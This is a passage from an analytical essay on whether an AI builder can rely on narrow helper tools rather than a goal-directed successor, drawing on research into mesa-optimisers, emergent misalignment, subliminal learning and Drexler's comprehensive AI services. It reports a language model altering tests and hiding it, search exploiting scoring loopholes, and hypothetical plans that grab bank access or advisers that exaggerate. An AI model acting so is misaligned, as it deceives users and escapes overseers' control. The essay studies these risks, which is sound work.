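The network was rewarded in training for predicting how often Leela's search program would examine each move. Networks can also learn to plan without a search program to imitate. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a network of 1.29 million parameters by rewarding it for its results. They could read its planned box movements from its internal activity, and correctly predicted over 90 per cent of them 50 steps in advance.

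The network also tended to walk in circles at the start of a level, although every step reduced its reward by 0.1 points. When the researchers let it compute for six extra steps before it moved, about three quarters of these early circles disappeared. The network had apparently learned to give up some reward to get more time to plan.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later paper by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), explains much of the mechanism. Groups of units represent the direction in which each box will move. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, abandons paths that run into walls, and suppresses the weaker of two competing routes. The researchers call the network a mesa-optimiser. They also found that its internal scores for paths, unlike the reward used in training, include no penalty for each step. It usually prefers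 short paths, but only because they connect to a target sooner. Knowing this, the researchers could make it take the longer of two routes.

### Planning inside a game

The Sokoban network therefore has a learned objective that differs from the one its trainers specified, as Hubinger and colleagues predicted. However, this objective covers only the game, as a chess engine's goal does. The network receives a picture of a grid and outputs one of four moves. It gets extra computing time by walking in circles. Computing time helps with nearly any goal, but the network can get more only by making moves in the game.

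A helper could lose this protection if its task included part of the outside world, as with the theorem prover that could tamper with its checker. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in 2025, did something similar when users asked it to write programs. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts that the model sometimes made a program return the values the tests expected instead of solving the problem, and sometimes changed the tests. Users reported that it also hid what it had done.

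The page comes from a campaign against building superintelligent AI, but its account of the cheating quotes Anthropic's documentation. It argues that developers can't get a docile AI tool just by wanting one, because training rewards any cheating that goes undetected. The example supports that claim for a general language model that works on people's computers, but it is much weaker evidence about a network that sees only a Sokoban grid.

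### Training from scratch or cutting down a general model

A builder could try to keep knowledge of the outside world out of a helper by training it from scratch on its task alone. This worked for Leela, but may fail for other tasks. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained 40 small networks only on a *parity* problem, and none had learned it after two billion examples. The task was to determine whether a certain set of 16 digits in a string of ones and zeros contained an odd number of ones.

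They then trained 40 networks on a mixture that also included four easier problems, each using a different four of the 16 digits. This time 27 learned the hard problem, most of them within 200 million examples, although only a fifth of the examples were about it. The networks probably learned to work out the four small parities first and then combine them.

Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and note that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad collection of text. But if a helper's task has the same structure, the builder may have to teach it a wider range of skills than the task seems to need. Hubinger and colleagues argue that wider training also makes learned search more likely.

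The alternative is to start with a general model and remove whatever the helper doesn't need. One method is *pruning*, in which developers delete the units that matter least to the chosen task and then retrain the rest. Michaud and colleagues tried this on small networks that had learned two unrelated families of parity problems. They pruned as much as they could while keeping the networks' skill at one family, but a little retraining could often still recover some skill at the other. A training penalty that pushed all the connections of unneeded units towards zero removed the unwanted skill much more thoroughly.

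They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to specialise it in predicting Python code. Pruning and retraining needed much less data than training a new model from scratch or teaching one to imitate a larger model. But after enough retraining, deleting units at random worked about as well as deleting the least important ones, which suggests that the model had no separate set of units for Python. The researchers did not test what the pruned language models could still do outside Python. A builder who prunes a general model therefore can't assume that this removes its unwanted abilities or any unwanted goals.

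### When narrow training has broad effects

The usual way to specialise a general model is *fine-tuning*, which means training it further on examples of one task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that language models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*.

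*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a similar experiment with Llama-3.3-70B. After researchers fine-tuned the model on risky financial data, the share of its answers that they classed as misaligned rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. Adjusting its internal activity towards honesty as it answered reduced the misaligned share to between 21 and 24 per cent.

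According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect appears across model families, sizes and methods of fine-tuning. It appears even when developers train only a tiny addition to the network and leave the rest unchanged. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think the model infers a bad intention from the examples, and others think something in the training process favours a broad change over a narrow one. A third explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character, or *persona*, that the model can already imitate.

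*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports the most direct test of the persona explanation. The researchers identified a pattern of internal activity in a model before fine-tuning. After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, but none were misaligned when the researchers removed the pattern throughout fine-tuning. Adding the pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers without any fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would later answer badly.

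A model can give bad answers without having a goal, just as it can write a schemer's letter without sharing the schemer's aim. Measurements of misalignment are also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes a finding that the measured rate changes substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. The usual tests also don't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Whether or not it has a goal, a helper that gives harmful advice outside its training examples is still a problem for a builder that needs reliable answers.

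If the persona explanation is correct, it gives a builder a reason to prefer training from scratch. A network trained only on chess positions has no human villains to imitate, whereas a general language model has learned about many from its training text and may retain that knowledge after it is narrowed to one task.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Checking the training examples for harmful content might not be enough. In *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, one language model passes on a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the set-up:

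1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model that its favourite colour is emerald.
2. They ask it to generate sequences of numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers without showing it the instruction.
4. They ask the student for its favourite colour. Subliminal learning has occurred if it has become more likely to answer "emerald".

The student may also become more likely to show a related trait instead of the teacher's own, so a developer who tests only for the teacher's trait could miss the change.

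*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to one *direction* in the network, a pattern of activity that researchers can strengthen or remove. In one experiment, they strengthened a direction associated with cats while a teacher generated data unrelated to cats. A student trained on the data then gave cat-related answers about 20 times as often as the original model. When the researchers removed the direction from the training data, the student didn't acquire the trait.

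Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student started from the same base model, but generally not when they started from different ones. A builder would often create the conditions for it, because it could save a great deal of work by starting a helper from a copy of its own network and writing the helper's practice problems or model answers itself. Those problems could look innocent and still carry some of the builder's traits.

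### Whether inherited traits would suit the builder

This might seem helpful to the builder, which would presumably prefer that any goals a helper acquires match its own. Such a helper would have no reason to sabotage the factory, and the builder might not need to look for learned goals at all.

The evidence gives little support for relying on this transfer. The experiments transferred simple preferences, such as a liking for cats or emerald. They did not show that a student acquires a complicated goal or adapts its behaviour to pursue one when circumstances change. A student may also pick up a related preference. This is harmless when it prefers another shade of green, but it would matter more if the builder wanted to bend metal and the helper learned to value casting it. As Salib argued about copies, even a perfect copy can become a rival if its goal refers to whoever holds it.

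The builder might also pass on traits it doesn't want. Llama-3.3-70B gave no misaligned answers when tested before fine-tuning, but it gave some after fine-tuning on financial data alone. If it could already imitate a harmful persona, the earlier test didn't reveal this. A builder that did equally well on such a test could start a helper from its own network, then bring out similar behavior by training the helper on a narrow task.

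Even a successful transfer of the builder's goals would defeat the helper's purpose. A helper that shares those goals will choose its answers for their effects on the world, and may withhold a true answer if it thinks the builder would misuse it. It is then in effect a small successor, and the builder again has to establish that their goals match. It is safer to start from an unrelated network and, where possible, train it on measurements or on results from a program such as Lean's kernel.

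### Dangerous plans from a search without goals

Even if a helper has no goals about the world, its answers may still be dangerous. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a powerful search can find solutions that its users neither expected nor intended. One of his examples is an experiment in which a program evolved electronic circuits to produce a regular oscillating signal. One successful circuit worked as a radio receiver, picking up and amplifying signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory instead of generating its own.

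The program selected circuits only by their scores. It had no goal involving radio or the computers, but the laboratory happened to contain something that a circuit could use. A planner that searches through possible actions in the world has much more to use, including people, companies and other AI systems.

A tool's plan can also make use of the tool itself. Stuart Armstrong, who helped design the counterfactual oracle, argues this in a forum post, *Tools want to become agents*. He imagines asking a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources and may be better than anything else at getting things done. For almost any goal, then, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal. This plan would work better with a more capable tool.

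This need not be explicit in the plan. The plan might create an agent as a side effect of a complicated project, or copy the tool's software into an agent somebody else has designed. It might also get people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice, which would indirectly make the tool an agent. Armstrong describes the tool as "motivated" to bring this about, but the argument holds without that motivation. Suppose a builder asks for the cheapest way to supply its factory with steel for ten years. A planner scores a fixed contract at 70 and monthly negotiations by the builder at 75. If it scores a plan that gives it access to the factory's bank account at 90, it will rank that plan first, even if it has no preference about whether anyone follows the plan.

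A commenter replied that tools do nothing by default and can be told when to stop. The commenter argued that a tool told to make a million paper clips and then stop won't create an agent with a lasting goal of making paper clips, because such an agent would not stop. Another participant answered that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop could obey and still suggest a plan that contains an agent, which would begin work when somebody carried out the plan.

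The builder therefore has to restrict the plan as well as the planner. The builder could require every step to finish by a certain date and use only listed resources. It would be more effective to limit the planner's search to options that can't include an agent. The first commenter pointed out that Google Maps doesn't send you to Timbuktu when you ask for the way to Tunbridge Wells. It also can't tell you to put it in charge of the traffic lights, because it searches only routes along existing roads.

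Another commenter thought the danger begins when a system can model itself and consider changes to itself. They imagined a machine with two modules, one of which isn't needed for the current problem. When asked to solve the problem as cheaply as possible, the machine sells the idle module on eBay. The request has a specification gap because it doesn't mention that the owner will need the module tomorrow. The machine could find this option only because its search included changes to itself.

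A defender of Armstrong's argument agreed that it clearly works in a toy setting and that the main question is how far it applies outside one. This depends largely on what the builder wants. It can safely ask for the best shape for a bracket, because every possible answer describes a piece of metal. A ten-year business strategy can involve almost anything, and a rule that excludes every kind of agent would also exclude hiring a manager. The builder can inspect such a plan, but it has no easy way to test whether one of the steps will produce an agent.

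### Looking for a learned goal

The builder can start by listing what the helper's network received as input during training, what its outputs could affect, and what earned it reward. This doesn't require understanding the network. If all three concern only a Sokoban grid, a goal about the builder's bank account has no obvious way to arise.

For helpers with wider training, the builder can change the consequences of an answer and see whether the answer changes, as Kenton and colleagues did with their mouse. This can reveal a goal that the builder thought to test for, but it may fail if the helper can tell it is being tested or if the goal affects its answers only in rare circumstances.

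The builder can also look inside the network, often with a *probe*, a simple program that researchers train to read information from the network's activity. But a probe can pick up activity that merely accompanies the cause of a behaviour. In the Sokoban network, researchers used a probe for the player's own movements to choose which activity to alter. At best, this changed the player's next move as intended about 21 per cent of the time. When Taufeeque and colleagues instead altered units they had identified by studying the network's mechanism, they succeeded 53 per cent of the time. A probe for goals could likewise pick up something that usually accompanies a goal when the network has no goal.

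Even a correct account of a mechanism may not predict what the network does. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the Leela network would choose if its later layers had no effect. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the winning move, but the network finally chose another. Its look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the later layers favoured safe moves over sacrifices and overrode the right answer. Someone who had studied only the look-ahead would have expected the network to solve them. When the researchers counteracted the preference for safe moves, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

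A helper may contain a planning process that has little influence on its final answers, or it may have a harmless planner and a bias elsewhere that changes those answers. To find out which, the builder has to trace the calculation through to the output.

That is hard even in small networks. Taufeeque and colleagues described the Sokoban network in detail but left 21 of its 96 channels unlabeled. Llama-3.3-70B has more than 50,000 times as many parameters. Researchers prevented emergent misalignment completely in one experiment, but only partly corrected it in a model that already had it. In both cases they had chosen the training that causes it and knew which answers to look for. A builder searching for an unknown goal has neither advantage. As of 2026, inspection can find some of the traits that researchers already suspect, but it can't establish that a large general model has no goals.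 Builders have better grounds for confidence in a small network they trained from scratch on a task with no connection to the outside world.

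## Whether many bounded services add up to general capability

Premise 4 says that helpers, directed by the builder, supply most of what a successor would. No single helper can do this. A theorem prover can't negotiate a steel contract or lay out a factory floor, while a successor might do both and learn new kinds of work as they came up. The premise therefore depends on what the builder can get from a large collection of helpers. Drexler's *comprehensive AI services*, or CAIS, is the most developed case that a collection is enough.

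### How a collection can be general

We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because of what she can already do. Learning ability and competence usually go together in humans, but Drexler points out that an expert would still be brilliant if a drug stopped her from forming new memories. AI developers routinely separate the two. A training algorithm does the learning, and the system they release can stay fixed.

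His argument for general capability builds on this separation:

1. General intelligence requires an open-ended ability to acquire new capabilities, because nobody can list every future task in advance.
2. In software, acquiring a capability means building a system that has it. The system that does the building need not change.
3. Building new systems can therefore be a service too. It takes a description of a task and returns a service that performs it.
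4. A collection that includes this service can keep growing to meet new requests. The collection is general, although each of its members is limited.

A service that builds other services seems to require another service to build it, and so on without end. Drexler answers that development services can build and upgrade one another, so no endless series is needed.

He also suggests how software could match a request to the right service. Neural networks often represent words, pictures or products as *vectors*, lists of numbers arranged so that similar things have similar lists. If tasks and services had vectors too, software could send each task to the nearest service. One way to measure nearness is to multiply the matching numbers and add the results. With two numbers per vector, a task at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 with a service at (0.8, 0.6) but only 0.6 with a service at (1, 0). Real vectors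 have tens to thousands of numbers. If no service were near the task, the software would pass the request to a development service. This process doesn't need a planner with goals, but somebody has to state the task first.

### Improvement without self-modification

AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for network designs and designing chips. None requires competence at everything. By 2017 researchers had programs that searched for better network designs and training algorithms, though people still had to define what the programs searched through. As services take over more of these tasks, each improvement speeds up the work that leads to the next. This process may produce agents, but Drexler denies that they are "a natural or necessary engine of progress in themselves".

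Self-driving cars show how systems can improve without modifying themselves. The cars send records of their journeys to a central developer, which can learn from millions of miles of driving a day. The developer then trains a new version, tests it and sends it to the whole fleet.

Drexler argues briefly that this process can extend to all of AI research. If advances in AI can automate every human task, they can automate the remaining tasks of AI research, because those are human tasks. The inference is valid, but it assumes that AI can automate every human task, and it would hold even if only agents could automate the hardest ones. Premise 4 therefore needs separate evidence that bounded services can automate those tasks.

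In Drexler's account, people direct the process, and their work shifts from technical details towards describing tasks and judging results. An AI builder could do this work instead, probably faster. Like people, it might be unable to write down everything it cares about. For people, Drexler proposes training a predictor of human approval on records of how they react to events and actions, and using it to reject bad options early. A builder could train a similar predictor on its own judgments. That predictor would contain a description of the builder's goals but need not pursue them.

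### Designing a faster chip

Suppose the builder wants a chip that runs its own computations faster. It could divide the project as follows:

1. The builder sets the aim. It decides which computations matter most, how much power the chip may use and how long it can wait.
2. A predictor estimates which computations the builder will be running in two years, when the chip is ready. The builder has to take this answer on trust.
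3. A search program proposes circuits. A simulator runs each one on sample computations and reports its speed and energy use.
4. A solver arranges the parts of the best circuits on the silicon so that nothing overlaps and every signal arrives in time. The builder can check both conditions.
5. A prover compares each new circuit with a simple, slow one that the builder already trusts. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and testing a billion of them per second would take about 585 years. A SAT solver can instead look for an input on which the two circuits differ, and supply a proof if there is none.
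6. The builder chooses a design, orders the chip and tests it.

One finished design might be 30 per cent faster than the old chip, while another might be 15 per cent faster and use half the power. The choice between them depends on the builder's goals, so no helper can make it. Drexler recommends that advisory services present several such options, with the costs, benefits and risks of each.

Drexler also proposes a way to keep the adviser from pushing one design. Suppose a design would bring the builder a gain of 80, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the builder will choose it. An adviser trained to maximise actual gains can expect 40. If it exaggerates the design's merits and raises the chance to 90 per cent, it can expect 72. Drexler would instead optimise the advice for the gain *if the builder accepts it*, which is 80 however persuasive the adviser is, so exaggeration would not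 increase the adviser's reward. The adviser still has to estimate that gain correctly, and the builder never learns how the designs it rejects would have turned out.

Helpers do most of the computing in this project, but the steps that stay with the builder limit how much the helpers can speed it up. The builder also has to know how to divide the work. For chips, it can copy a division that human engineers have refined for decades, but a new kind of project would have no existing division to copy.

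### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind has used automated search on parts of this kind of project. In May 2025 it described AlphaEvolve, which improves computer programs in a loop:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a second program that scores the results.
2. AlphaEvolve selects some earlier attempts and gives them to Google's Gemini language models, which propose changes to the code.
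3. It runs each changed program and scores it automatically.
4. It stores promising and varied programs as material for later attempts, then repeats the process.

The language models can make many bad suggestions without spoiling the result, because bad programs get low scores and drop out.

DeepMind reported gains in several parts of Google's operations. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google planned to include the change in a future AI chip. Verification confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. This is the weakest of the results, because software used later in the design process had independently found the same simplification.

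AlphaEvolve also made an important routine in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent. If the routine now runs at 1.23 times its old speed, it takes about 19 per cent less time, so it must have accounted for only about 5 per cent of the training time. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, so this is a small example of the recursion that Drexler described. A bounded search improved the process that produces its own components, and engineers could inspect and test the new code before they used it. But halving the training time would take 69 successive cuts of 1 per cent, and savings usually get harder to find after the first few.

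AlphaEvolve's search also found a previously unknown way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of numbers, including complex numbers, using 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method uses 49.

People still chose the problems and wrote the scoring programs. Terence Tao and three colleagues later tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that it was good at exploiting loopholes in a scoring program, so they had to put considerable effort into closing them. With every new search, a builder would face the same gap between what the program scores and what people want. The builder would also have to decide how to use the gains, since code that speeds up training works equally well for a theorem prover and for a successor.

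### Work that does not divide neatly

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed CAIS with Drexler several times, accepts much of the forecast. In *Comments on CAIS* (January 2019), he finds it plausible that AI services will be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman general AI. His main objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

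Ngo uses his own essay as an example of work that is hard to divide. While writing it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. That impression came from conversations, reading and years of background knowledge, and it kept changing as he wrote. He doesn't see how several services could share the job of understanding a high-level idea, or how one service that understood it could pass that understanding to another that writes essays.

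Drexler argues that organisations regularly do things none of their members could do alone, and that an organic chemist and a financial manager need little of each other's knowledge. He also cites a translation network that Noam Shazeer and colleagues built in 2017. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small "expert" networks, chosen from thousands. The experts all had the same design, but during training each specialised in particular features of meaning or grammar. So a division of labour can help even with a task that looks indivisible.

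The same network also supports Ngo's view. He accepts that advanced AI may have many parts, but he expects the parts to work best when training decides what each one does. Nobody assigned the translation experts their roles, and they developed peculiar specialities. A builder can rely on the limits of its helpers only if it knows what each of them does. Ngo also points out that if any useful piece of computation counts as a service, so does each lobe of a human brain, and a combination of such services can be as dangerous as any other agent.

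An AI builder can form the overall impression itself and ask helpers for bounded pieces of work, such as finding a passage or testing an inference. This may be enough to write Ngo's essay, but the builder still has to do the hardest thinking, and its helpers won't supply the right impression if the builder isn't clever enough to form it.

Ngo also observes that humans reuse most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need similar faculties, merging them into one system would be more efficient, especially if that system can pick up a new task without retraining. Merging also helps when a task has few examples to learn from. A service that forecasts how disruptive a new technology will be can't train on thousands of comparable technologies. A general reasoner might still be able to make the forecast, but a builder who has one has much less use for a collection of narrow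 services.

The blogger Scott Alexander raised a related doubt in his 2019 review of Drexler's report. He imagined a paper clip maker that used the AI methods of the time. It would study records of how people had made paper clips and suggest ways to make perhaps 10 per cent more, but it wouldn't get far beyond the strategies in its data. He expected this weakness to create pressure to build agents eventually. AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications show that a search can go beyond its examples when a program can score each attempt. Alexander's doubt applies more strongly to business strategies and other plans that the builder can score only by carrying them out.

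### When the whole system behaves like an agent

Even good services need something to coordinate them. Ngo considers an overseer service that combines other services to perform arbitrary tasks. It would need wide knowledge and superhuman planning, and it might have to run for a very long time to monitor complicated plans. If the overseer had goals, it could use all the other services to achieve them. Companies might create such a system deliberately. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, the owners may remove her and tell the system to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

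Drexler nevertheless rejects the idea that a system of services must turn into a single agent. A group of members with consistent preferences need not have consistent preferences itself. Suppose three services rank designs A, B and C:

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | A | B | C |
| Critic | B | C | A |
| Cost estimator | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No utility function fits these majorities, because A would have to score higher than itself. Drexler also points out that a client can ask one service to criticise another's proposal, and that services that are fixed functions can't negotiate or adjust their behaviour to suit another service's purpose.

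This refutes the claim that a collection must behave like an agent, but it doesn't show that a collection won't behave like one. If the owners break the deadlock by always following the cost estimator, the system can pursue low costs quite consistently. Drexler accepts that people could combine services into an agent and that one might emerge by accident.

This dispute changes when the builder is itself an AI, because the whole system is then supposed to behave like an agent. The builder supplies the goals, and the services extend what it can do. If the system protects itself and gathers resources, the builder has no reason for alarm, because it intended that. Drexler thinks it would be natural for organisations or AI agents that use services to pursue such aims. The arrangement therefore protects the builder's goals, but not anyone who is in the builder's way.

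The builder itself worries about creating a second agent inside the system. It can avoid using an overseer service by coordinating the helpers itself, as it did when it designed the chip. But ten helpers can exchange work in 45 pairings, and a thousand helpers in 499,500, so the builder would soon be tempted to delegate the coordination. A coordinator with wide knowledge, long-running tasks and authority over every other helper would be very close to a successor. Automatically matching tasks to services can take over some of the routine work, and the builder can give each helper a fixed budget and deadline, but the builder or a coordinator must still decide which tasks a project needs.

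A second agent could also develop through selection. Suppose the builder has several maintenance advisers and regularly replaces those it consults least. If two are equally accurate but one's reports tend to prompt further questions, the builder will consult that one more, keep it and make variants of it. After many rounds, the builder may have advisers that are very good at seeming necessary, although it never asked for this. Drexler similarly warns that if AI companies succeed by attracting demand, competition will often favour advice that is appealing but harmful. The builder can reduce this problem by judging advisers on how often machines break down instead of how often it consults them.

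### What language models changed

Drexler published his report in January 2019, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early large language model. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single kind of model proved able to translate, summarise, hold a conversation and write code. By 2023 he had conceded that this significantly weakened his argument that putting broad abilities into a single system would be more complicated than building separate services. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably build them. He still saw no persuasive argument that powerful, unified agents would be more valuable than systems of task-focused ones. Developers continued to specialise general models through fine-tuning and instructions, and he noted that a general model makes specialisation easier.

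A builder could make the helpers by giving copies of one general model different instructions, which would be much cheaper than training a hundred helpers separately. But these helpers would be similar despite their different roles, and Drexler's safeguards against collusion depend on competitors and critics that differ in both training and role. Three independent critics that each miss 10 per cent of flaws would together miss only 0.1 per cent, while three copies with identical blind spots would still miss 10 per cent. Subliminal learning is also more likely between copies.

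Drexler's later retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, claims that events have supported his view. He produced it by editing Claude's summary of the core of his 27 articles on the subject. It describes AI as a pool of resources that people can organise into workflows, with some systems proposing plans, others criticising them and others carrying out bounded tasks. It says that systems with many components now dominate AI, and that "agentic" workflows organise behaviour around tasks instead of autonomous goals. It also argues that AI can speed up its own development without a breakthrough in self-improvement, because AI is not a single entity that improves itself.

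It supports the first claim with a February 2024 statement by Berkeley AI Research that the best results increasingly come from systems with multiple components. AlphaEvolve is one such system, combining language models, a store of earlier programs and an automatic scorer. The claim about agentic workflows is harder to accept without evidence about the components. A workflow may give a bounded job to a general model that can run software, read about its circumstances and try another approach when the first one fails. Calling that job a task does not show that the model has no goals beyond it. Current systems support Drexler's view that developers can get broad capability by combining components, but many of those components are much less narrow than the services he described in 2019.

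## Whether agents outperform tools

Helpers could cover every kind of work and still do it worse than an agent would. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes the fullest case for this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Like Karnofsky, he uses "tool" to mean a system that leaves people to act on its answers, whereas his agents act by themselves and learn from the results. He expects agents to earn more because they needn't wait for people, and to become more intelligent because acting helps them learn. If he is right about both, premise 4 is doubtful, because the builder's helpers will be slower and less intelligent than a successor.

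### The human in the loop

Gwern's economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule for calculating how much a whole process speeds up when one part gets faster. If a step takes 10 per cent of the time, eliminating it raises output by only 11 per cent (1/0.9), because the other steps take as long as before. If a person overseeing a share-trading program accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the program cannot more than double the speed of trading, so the firm has a strong reason to remove the person.

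People also make mistakes. In advanced chess, players compete with the help of chess programs. Gwern recounts that grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players were leaving most of the play to the programs and picking from their suggestions. From around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

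An AI builder avoids most of this delay because it can read a helper's answer immediately and act on it without waiting for anybody. But by Amdahl's law, whichever step stays slow limits the overall speedup, and once the helpers are fast enough, that step is the builder's own thinking.

### How much the builder can delegate

Let d be the *delegable share*, the fraction of the builder's work that it can hand to helpers, measured by how long the work would take the builder. If helpers do that part s times as fast, the builder's total output grows by a factor of

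1 / ((1 − d) + d/s).

If the builder delegates 90 hours of a 100-hour job to helpers that are a hundred times as fast, they finish their part in 0.9 hours, and the builder still needs 10 hours for the rest. The job then takes 10.9 hours, so the builder gets through about 9 times as much work as before. If it delegates 99 hours, the job takes 1.99 hours, and the builder gets through about 50 times as much.

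| Delegable share | Output with helpers 100 times as fast | Output with infinitely fast helpers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 91 times | 1,000 times |

If the successor and the helpers both work a hundred times as fast as the builder, a builder that can delegate 90 per cent of its work to the helpers produces only 9 per cent as much as the successor. To produce half as much, it must be able to delegate about 99 per cent. If the successor and the helpers are only ten times as fast as the builder, 89 per cent is enough. Premise 4 therefore becomes harder to satisfy as AI gets faster, because the builder's own thinking takes up more of the total time.

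These figures also affect whether the builder should make a successor. Suppose that the builder values only output and that a successor with different goals would be worth nothing to it. If the builder can delegate 90 per cent of its work, it should make the successor whenever the chance of shared goals exceeds about 9 per cent, but that threshold rises to about 50 per cent if it can delegate 99 per cent.

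The formula leaves out the time it takes to hand over work. Suppose a job would take the builder an hour. A helper does it in 36 seconds, but the builder spends three minutes stating the task and checking the answer. The job takes 3.6 minutes, so the gain is about 17 times instead of 100. If the helper can accept a ten-hour job for the same three minutes of attention, the job takes nine minutes and the gain is about 67 times. So the builder gains much more from helpers that can work for a long time without supervision.

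The AI can also speed up the tenth of the work that it can't delegate. If faster chips halve the time that tenth takes, and helpers do the rest a hundred times faster, its overall speedup rises from 9 times to about 17. Faster hardware was the one improvement that Salib considered fairly safe.

Advanced chess suggests that relying on helpers limits quality as well as speed. Once a helper is better than the builder at some kind of decision, the builder makes the result worse by overruling it. On a bounded question, such as which move is best, the builder can defer to the helper. It can't defer when the decision depends on its own goals or on weighing the work of several helpers against one another. A more intelligent director would make some of those decisions better.

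### Whether an agent can always imitate a tool

Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to do nothing but give an answer, as a tool does, and it can do better than the tool when other actions would help.

He says this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and looks far enough ahead to benefit from its exploration. He also concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train. The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, so it doesn't show which of them a builder with a fixed number of chips should train. A system trained only on one task may do that task better than an agent that also had to learn when to act.

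The proof also covers only an agent's abilities, so it doesn't address the builder's worry about how a successor will use them. A successor may be able to behave like a theorem prover and still prefer to take over the factory.

Neither reply refutes a narrower version of the argument. A successor could direct the same helpers as the builder, so if it is more capable than the builder, it can achieve more with them. Its advantage comes from the work that neither can delegate, so its relative advantage shrinks as the delegable share, d, grows. Suppose the helpers are again a hundred times as fast as the builder, and the successor does the undelegated work ten times as fast as the builder. If d is 90 per cent, the successor achieves about 53 times the original output and the builder about 9 times. If d is 99 per cent, the figures are about 92 and 50.

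### Learning by choosing

Gwern considers the intellectual argument more important than the economic one. A system learns more from the same effort if it can choose what to compute, what to study and what to try. He finds such choices at every level of machine learning. A network can focus on the relevant parts of its input and decide how long to keep computing. A training program can pick the examples from which the network will learn most. Another program can search for a better network design. A system can also choose which real-world experiment to run next.

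Choosing each test based on earlier results can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a part fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and the builder wants to find that temperature to within a degree. Testing parts at random temperatures would take on the order of a thousand tests. Testing at 500 degrees, then repeatedly at the middle of whichever half still contains the answer, takes ten, because 2^10 is 1,024. In general, the number of tests needed to reach an error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε if they are random, but only in proportion to log(1/ε) if they are well chosen.

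Gwern's best example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which brought it to about the level of a professional. It then played against itself and learned from winning and losing. This took it into positions that no human game had reached, and it became superhuman. Gwern argues that a system that learns only from a fixed dataset gives its best guess from that data and can't improve any further.

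But most of the choices on his list don't require a helper with goals about the world. The halving rule for the temperature tests fits in a few lines of code and only determines where to test next. AlphaGo chose its moves to win, but its goal concerned only the board. Gwern counts all such choosing as a form of agency. A builder that worries about rivals can let its helpers choose freely, but only inside a computation, a game or a simulator.

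Real-world experiments are harder to delegate to a predictor because they give it another way to make events fit its forecasts. If it is rewarded for accurately forecasting machine breakdowns and is also allowed to choose which maintenance schedules to test, it could score very well by choosing a schedule under which the machines hardly run, so they rarely break down. The builder can prevent this by approving each experiment, or by rewarding the predictor for information about a fixed set of machines that it can't alter, but both take some of the builder's attention.

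AI research depends heavily on choosing experiments well. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that final training runs account for a small share of what OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spend on computing for research and development. Helpers can run experiments and rank possible experiments by how much each would reduce a stated uncertainty. Someone still has to decide which uncertainties are worth reducing, and that depends on what the builder wants to do with the answer.

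### Long tasks and wanting

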